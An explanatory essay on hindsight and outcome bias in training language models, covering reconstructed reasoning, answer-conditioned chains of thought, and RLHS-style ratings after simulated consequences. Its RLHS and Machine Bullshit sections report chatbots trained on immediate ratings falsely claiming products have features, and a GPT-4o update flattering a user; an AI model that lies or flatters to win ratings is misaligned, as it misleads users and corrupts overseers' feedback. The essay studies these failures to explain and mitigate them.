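The problem returns when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning corresponds to the doctor's train of thought. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the probability of the answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have written. That sum differs from the probability the same model would give if it answered immediately. A grader can calculate the exact probability of one line of reasoning followed by the answer, but not the sum.

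Human text has the same gap, because people seldom write down the thoughts that led to their words. If engineers want a model to think before it writes as a person would, they have to supply the missing thoughts, most obviously by inferring them from the finished text.

### Reconstructing the missing reasoning

The best-known early method is STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022). As *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it, STaR trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches the correct answer. When the model fails, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and has it generate reasoning that leads there. In 2023, Phan and colleagues introduced TRICE, which treats the reasoning as a latent variable to correct the bias that comes from conditioning on the answer.

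Reasoning inferred from an answer can be sound training material. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) uses Fisher's identity to show that training a model on thoughts drawn with their true probabilities given the answer changes the model in the same direction as raising the probability of the answer.

This does not exaggerate rare thoughts, as a count of cases shows. Out of 100,000 patients, the doctor in the example scans 899, and 800 of those bring the lost patient to mind. The doctor also thinks of the lost patient in 200 of the 99,101 cases without a scan. Someone who filled in every thought correctly would therefore record the memory for 1,000 patients, or 1 per cent of them. The rate rises to 89 per cent only if engineers fill in thoughts just for the patients who were scanned.

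A model can learn the right probability of an act even from records that contain invented thoughts. Suppose a storyteller attributes every scan to the memory of the lost patient and never mentions that memory otherwise. A model that learned these records perfectly would recall the patient in 0.9 per cent of cases and order a scan in exactly those cases, so its scan rate would match the records. But it would have learned the wrong reasons for scanning, which matters when it meets a case unlike those in the records.

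Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) come closest to applying the full correction to ordinary text. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, they describe web text as the compressed result of a longer human thought process. They split documents into passages of about eight sentences and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning behind each one. Then they trained a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on the passages, each preceded by these generated thoughts.

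The original mathematical text was limited to 480 million words or parts of words. A model trained repeatedly on this text scored 5.7 per cent on a test of competition mathematics. One trained on paraphrases that included reasoning scored 19.4 per cent, and one trained on the text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts inserted scored 25.4 per cent. A model trained on many times more original text, without repetition, scored 11.2 per cent. The experiment shows that reconstructed reasoning can be useful, but it doesn't test the correction for hindsight, because the thoughts were not weighted.

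A second experiment did use weights. The small model learned both to write thoughts before a passage and to infer them afterwards. For each passage it inferred four possible thoughts, gave each an importance weight, and kept one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the example of the doctor's scan, if it had inferred one thought A and one thought B, each with a 50 per cent chance, it would have kept A 89 per cent of the time, which is the correct rate. The researchers trained a new model on the results and repeated the process. Mathematics scores rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers also trained the models on the test's own practice problems.

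Increasing the number of inferred thoughts from one to eight improved results, both on the bound and in mathematics. With only one thought there is nothing to choose between, so the improvement is evidence that the weighting helps. The results come from one small model and mostly mathematical text, and they measure how well the model solves problems and predicts text, not whether its thoughts match the writers'.

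*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on documents in which a larger language model had inserted reasoning to connect the parts. The test measured the trained model's logarithmic score on ordinary web text it had not seen. With 32 insertions per document, it predicted this text as well as an ordinary model would with an estimated 1.8 times as much original training text. The figure for simple paraphrases was 1.48 times. This is more direct evidence that reconstructed thoughts improve predictions of what people write, though some of the gain may come from knowledge that the larger model passed on.

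### Reasoning written towards a known answer

Other methods also let the writer of the thoughts see the finished text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) generates a line of thinking from a whole document. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model inserts thoughts between segments of a text. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) expands phrases in scientific papers such as "it follows that" into full derivations.

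*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) selects thoughts in almost the same way as the judge in the two-thoughts example. The system finds sentences that are hard to predict but follow from what came before. A model writes several explanatory notes for each sentence, and the system revises them and keeps the one that makes the following text most predictable. This selection doesn't account for how likely the note was beforehand. A note that gave away the next sentence would score very well, so the system filters out notes that repeat or closely paraphrase it. The filter catches the most blatant hindsight, but a note can still emphasise just the facts that turn out to matter.

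The notes cut perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by between 0.42 and 7.29, depending on the text. Part of that reduction comes from hindsight, because the system chose the notes for lowering perplexity. A comparison of two 680-million-parameter models provides better evidence. The one trained on text with notes scored up to 2.07 percentage points higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, and during those tests it had no notes written with knowledge of the answers.

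Lee and colleagues measured how much harm knowing the answer can do. The model Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. The researchers kept only reasoning that ended correctly and trained a copy of the model on each set. On a standard test, the copy trained on reasoning written without the answer scored 95.1 per cent, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on reasoning written with the answer scored 78.9 per cent. On harder competition problems, they scored 71.7 and 44.4 per cent.

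All the final answers were correct, so checking them could not have revealed the difference. The model stated the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 47 per cent of the time when it had been shown the answer, compared with 27 per cent when it had not. The copy trained on the reasoning written with the answer in view also tended to state an answer early, even though it was not given the answers to new problems. It failed to finish within the allowed length on 7.4 per cent of problems, compared with 0.4 per cent for the other copy.

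Most of the harm came from the request to reach the answer. With the answer still visible, telling the model to derive it first raised the trained copy's score from 78.9 to 90.7, and two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7 and 94.3. The mathematics of inferred thoughts helps explain this. Both sets of reasoning were selected for reaching the right answer. When the model succeeded without seeing the answer, it was reasoning as it normally does when it succeeds, so its reasoning had the right probabilities given the answer. But it would seldom have written the reasoning it produced when working towards a known answer.

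Telling a model to hide the answer doesn't stop the answer from biasing it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much surer a model becomes of each next word when it can see the answer. When the model was instructed not to reveal the answer, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but the answer's measured influence increased. The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Having the model first outline abstract steps, without details of the answer, worked better. A version trained to do this improved later test results by up to 10 points over the instructions.

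### Learning to infer reasoning

Engineers can train a model to infer the reasoning that another model would have produced, instead of asking for a justification. Korman trained such an "inverse model" on a small model's own successful reasoning. The inverse model found reasoning that led the small model to the right answer on 30 per cent of the number puzzles the small model had never solved. Training on the inferred reasoning raised the small model's success rate on hard puzzles from 8 to 19 per cent. More reinforcement learning raised it to 23 per cent, but training on the inferred reasoning worked better when the model could make 8 or 32 attempts.

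The gains were smaller on school mathematics problems. Korman attributes this to the form of the answers, an explanation close to the reversibility limit. The answer to a puzzle is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much of how to find it, whereas the answer to a school problem is a single number.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to infer reasoning. They worried that a model given the answer would copy it into its thoughts, so they trained theirs on reasoning written without the answer, giving more weight to reasoning that more often led to a correct answer. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 51.4 per cent for ordinary training on the same problems.

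Neither method applies the full correction for improbable thoughts. Korman keeps any inferred reasoning that leads the small model to the right answer, and leaves importance weights for future work. Zhou and colleagues use weights, but because exact weights vary too much for long texts, they replace the ratio of the prior to the guessing probability with an average per word. Suppose a 1,000-word line of reasoning is a million times less likely under the prior than under the guesses. The exact weight would shrink by a factor of a million, but theirs would shrink by only 1.4 per cent. That may be a good compromise for training a model to solve problems, but using it to estimate how likely an answer was would repeat most of the judge's mistake.

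These problems have correct answers, and training aims to produce them more often. An imitator also needs to reproduce the reasoning behind people's mistakes, in the right proportions, and there is usually no record of that reasoning to compare with. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur, a family of language models trained on human behaviour in experiments, on a new task that involved gathering evidence before choosing. The models performed close to chance, no better than comparable models without that training, and did not use people's strategy.

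## When should training use outcomes?

An imitator of the doctor should order scans for 10 per cent of tired patients, because that is how often the doctor orders them. Outcomes help to show whether the doctor should order more. In the constructed example where every patient had a tumour, a scan made catching it nine times more likely. That is a good reason to scan more patients, but it doesn't change how often this doctor orders scans. Developers can therefore use outcomes when judging an act and leave them out when estimating how likely a person is to do it.

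### Ratings before and after the consequences

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. People usually judge the answers at the end of a conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice, so they have to predict its consequences, partly from what the model has just told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic.

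In one of their examples, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop's data don't list a resolution for the cheapest set, which costs $1,010. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that this set had 8K, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with their remedy recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K.

The remedy is to simulate the consequences and show them to the rater before asking for a rating. An earlier version of *RLHS* presented the idea as delaying the feedback, but waiting is slow, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice raises ethical problems. In the simulated version, the customer decides what to buy, and a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of an act, generates the result. The world model doesn't receive the conversation, so what the chatbot says can change what the customer buys but not how that purchase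 turns out.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of sets with no stated resolution have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0, so buying such a set is worth −0.4 on average. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the set is 90 per cent likely to have 8K, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.8 and gives a high rating. If the rating comes after a simulated result, lying scores −0.4 on average, while an honest answer that leads to no purchase scores 0.

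Liang and colleagues rightly say that the method tolerates errors in the world model, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort that model's predictions. But training can still reward lies that happen to fit an existing error. If the world model wrongly predicts that 60 per cent of these sets have 8K, the same lie earns 0.2, more than honesty earns.

Their theorem deals with a different error, which comes from ending the simulation too soon. It assumes that the rater prefers the first of two histories with probability σ(β × the difference in their total reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. Each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, and the best and worst possible rewards for a single step differ by D. Stopping after N steps then changes the difference in total reward by at most

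γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. A long enough simulation therefore brings the rater's choices as close as desired to those of someone who sees the whole future.

The theorem assumes that the rater correctly values what they see, and it doesn't cover inaccurate simulations. A reward model can also learn the wrong preference from comparisons of single results. Suppose some advice has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average loss of 1.1. It still beats doing nothing in nine comparisons out of ten, so a reward model trained on a reliable rater's comparisons would favour it. Showing the rater several simulated results for each piece of advice would reduce this problem.

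### The experiments and what followed

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options with eight features apiece, which the chatbot could see and the customer couldn't. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and gave the ratings. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for none. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

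| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after results simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The last row suggests that the world model needn't be more capable than the chatbot. But the world model there only had to determine whether a product met a requirement, which is much easier than predicting the effects of medical advice.

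In one study, 200 people each used one of two shopping chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, choosing questions from a menu and reading answers generated in advance. Immediately afterwards, the first chatbot, trained on immediate ratings, received an average rating of 3.74 out of 5, and the second, trained with hindsight, received 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 for the first and 3.71 for the second. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second, a difference that the immediate ratings did not reveal.

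The simulated customer also imitates people, so Liang and colleagues compared it with real ones. In ten shopping scenarios with 30 people each, it always preferred the same chatbot as the majority, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Matching the majority is weak evidence about how often a minority of customers would see through a lie.

There seems to be no independent replication of these results, which Liang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined models from the first study more closely. When a chatbot had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, training on immediate ratings raised the rate at which it claimed the feature was present from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. When the chatbot had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8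 to 67.9 per cent. Answers to separate questions about the facts suggested that training had weakened the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than their ability to identify it.

A related claim has held up less well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a standard version of this training made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the reading task. The reward model never received the story the questions were about, and in 86 to 88 per cent of examples the answering model received too short an excerpt to settle the question. With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

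That criticism doesn't apply directly to the shopping experiments, where the chatbots had the product data and could have told the truth. The reviewers also accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a related failure in April 2025, when an updated GPT-4o praised a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet".

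Christiano suggested on Arbital that letting users judge a system's behaviour suits weak systems, because they are unlikely to fool the users. Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2025, yet most of the human buyers advised by the version trained on immediate ratings had regrets.

Newer work uses hindsight to train agents that take many steps. *RELACE* (2026) calculates the probability that a frozen model gives to an act already taken, first from the original context and then with the final result added. The change indicates how much credit the act deserves, much as the ratio in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* does. This keeps the two probabilities separate, but a language model's estimate may not change as Bayes' rule requires when the result is added to its prompt. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) turns lessons from finished attempts into expectations that the model forms before its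 next attempt. Both methods train agents to succeed, so neither is a way to imitate people.

Longer chains of consequences are still difficult to simulate. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) used simulated social consequences to improve a model's answers, and the most common fault in its simulations was causal inconsistency.

### What one bad result shows about a decision

A rater often has only one real decision and its result to go on, as courts usually do. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that such a result can be evidence of how good the decision was. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to have no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that the lack of a weapon was irrelevant, because the jury must not "possess more information than the officer possessed". The dissenting judges thought it could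 help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer, since an unarmed man is less likely to have moved as though drawing a gun.

Bayes' rule also applies to the quality of the decision. In the essay's example, half of 200 decisions are bad. Bad decisions lead to bad results 75 per cent of the time and good decisions 25 per cent of the time, so a bad result raises the probability of a bad decision from 50 to 75 per cent. That probability depends heavily on the starting rate. If only one decision in ten is bad, the odds of a bad decision after a bad result are 1/9 × 3, or 1 to 3, so three quarters of the people with bad results decided well.

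A result is evidence of a bad decision only if bad decisions produce it more often than good ones do. How much more often matters more than how terrible the result is. A sponge left inside a patient is better evidence of careless surgery than a fatal heart attack after the operation, because careful surgeons hardly ever leave sponges behind.

The result must also be relevant to a disputed fact. Suppose a father bets half of his children's money on black at roulette. Nobody disputes that he had a 52.6 per cent chance of losing, so the result is irrelevant to whether the bet was prudent. A result is also less useful when better evidence is available, such as a reliable recording of what the person saw. Jurors may give even a relevant result too much weight, so American judges can exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

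The case for ignoring results altogether is that people can only follow a standard they could have applied when they chose. The US Supreme Court accordingly rejected judging police officers' use of force with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". A more practical reason is that knowing the result can bias judgment. In the flood experiment described earlier, knowing about the flood more than doubled the share of people who condemned the city's decision. Both reasons are strongest when a full record of what the person knew survives. Without that record, excluding the result may mean relying on the account of someone with a motive to distort it.

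Developers can often avoid the dispute because they have many similar decisions to learn from. For example, they can ask how often scans catch tumours instead of whether one scan did. The essay treats large samples separately and notes that courts accept them more readily.

But a large sample can mislead an evaluator if the data leave out something the person knew. The doctor who feels for swellings finds more than three times as many tumours per scan as random scanning would. An evaluator given only the chart can't account for how the doctor chose patients, so it would overrate the scans that an imitator orders.

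### Does imitation preserve human mistakes?

An imitator trained without outcomes can repeat human mistakes that outcome data would correct. In the example where every patient has a tumour, a perfect imitator would keep scanning 10 per cent of them even if its designers had records showing that scanning everyone would catch five times as many tumours.

David Silver and Richard Sutton make a similar objection to relying on human judgement, in a passage quoted in notes on *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). If experts reward an act because it looks good, without regard to its consequences, the system can't discover good strategies that people underrate, a limit they call an "impenetrable ceiling". They want rewards to come from the environment instead. Copying the experts has the same limit and also reproduces their lapses.

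This is a convincing objection to pure imitation as a way to get the best results. Cohen and Hutter instead defend imitation on grounds of safety, but a commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* points out that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so their imitators may not be either. Neither objection is a reason to include outcomes in the estimate of what people do, because developers can train a second model to judge results.

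### Combining the two models

The first model learns P(a|s) from people's acts without their results, and the second learns from results how good each act is. Developers then combine them, for example with a quantiliser or the KL penalty described earlier. The penalty multiplies the human odds of an act by exp((difference in value)/β), where β is now the penalty's strength. Liang and colleagues give the objective with this penalty as the standard one for training on feedback, so ratings made in hindsight can supply the value while a model trained on demonstrations supplies the human odds.

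Suppose the value of the doctor's act is the chance of catching the tumour, which is 0.9 with a scan and 0.1 without, and β is 0.4. Training then multiplies the doctor's odds of scanning, 1 to 9, by e², or about 7.4, so the system scans 45 per cent of patients. The designers determine the size of this improvement over the doctor when they set β.

Suppose the human model had instead learned from an archive of caught tumours, and so estimated that the doctor scans half of all patients. The combined system would scan 88 per cent, because the outcome would count twice, once in the value and once in the estimate of human behaviour. The penalty would also understate how far the system had moved from the real doctor, because the system is 0.33 nats from the faulty human model but about 1.7 nats from the doctor. Extra scans may be welcome, but the same error would apply to a dangerous act that the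 second model overrates.

*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, separates the two questions. It first adjusts simulated investors to match statistics on real ones, such as how they buy and sell when markets move. It then tests the advice by running these investors through historical market data with and without the adviser. Hindsight can still affect the simulation if the investors run on a language model that has read about those markets.

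Outcomes can also affect predictions of human acts when one network both makes those predictions and learns from results. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that were supposed to act as students with a particular misconception. After feedback, they tended to abandon the misconception and solve the problem from scratch, and they did so almost as readily when the feedback addressed a different misconception. Greater problem-solving ability made the simulation less faithful. Training a network on results could therefore make it worse at predicting human mistakes, which is a reason to keep a separate copy for predicting people.

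Outcomes can also enter training through the description of the person. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) writes a description of a user from a recorded conversation, simulates the conversation, and revises the description after comparing the simulation with the record. The revised description could capture the user's lasting habits, but it could also include what the user happened to do that day. Testing it on the user's later conversations would help distinguish the two.

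Developers can reintroduce outcomes when they choose between versions of the human model. If they keep whichever version helps the combined system catch the most tumours, they will prefer one that predicts the doctor will scan half of all patients to one that correctly predicts 10 per cent. They should judge versions only by how well they predict what real people do. Once the combined system is in use, its own orders will also enter the hospital's records. Unless the hospital marks who made each decision, a new human model trained on those records would learn a scan rate somewhere between the doctor's 10 per cent and the system's 45 per cent.
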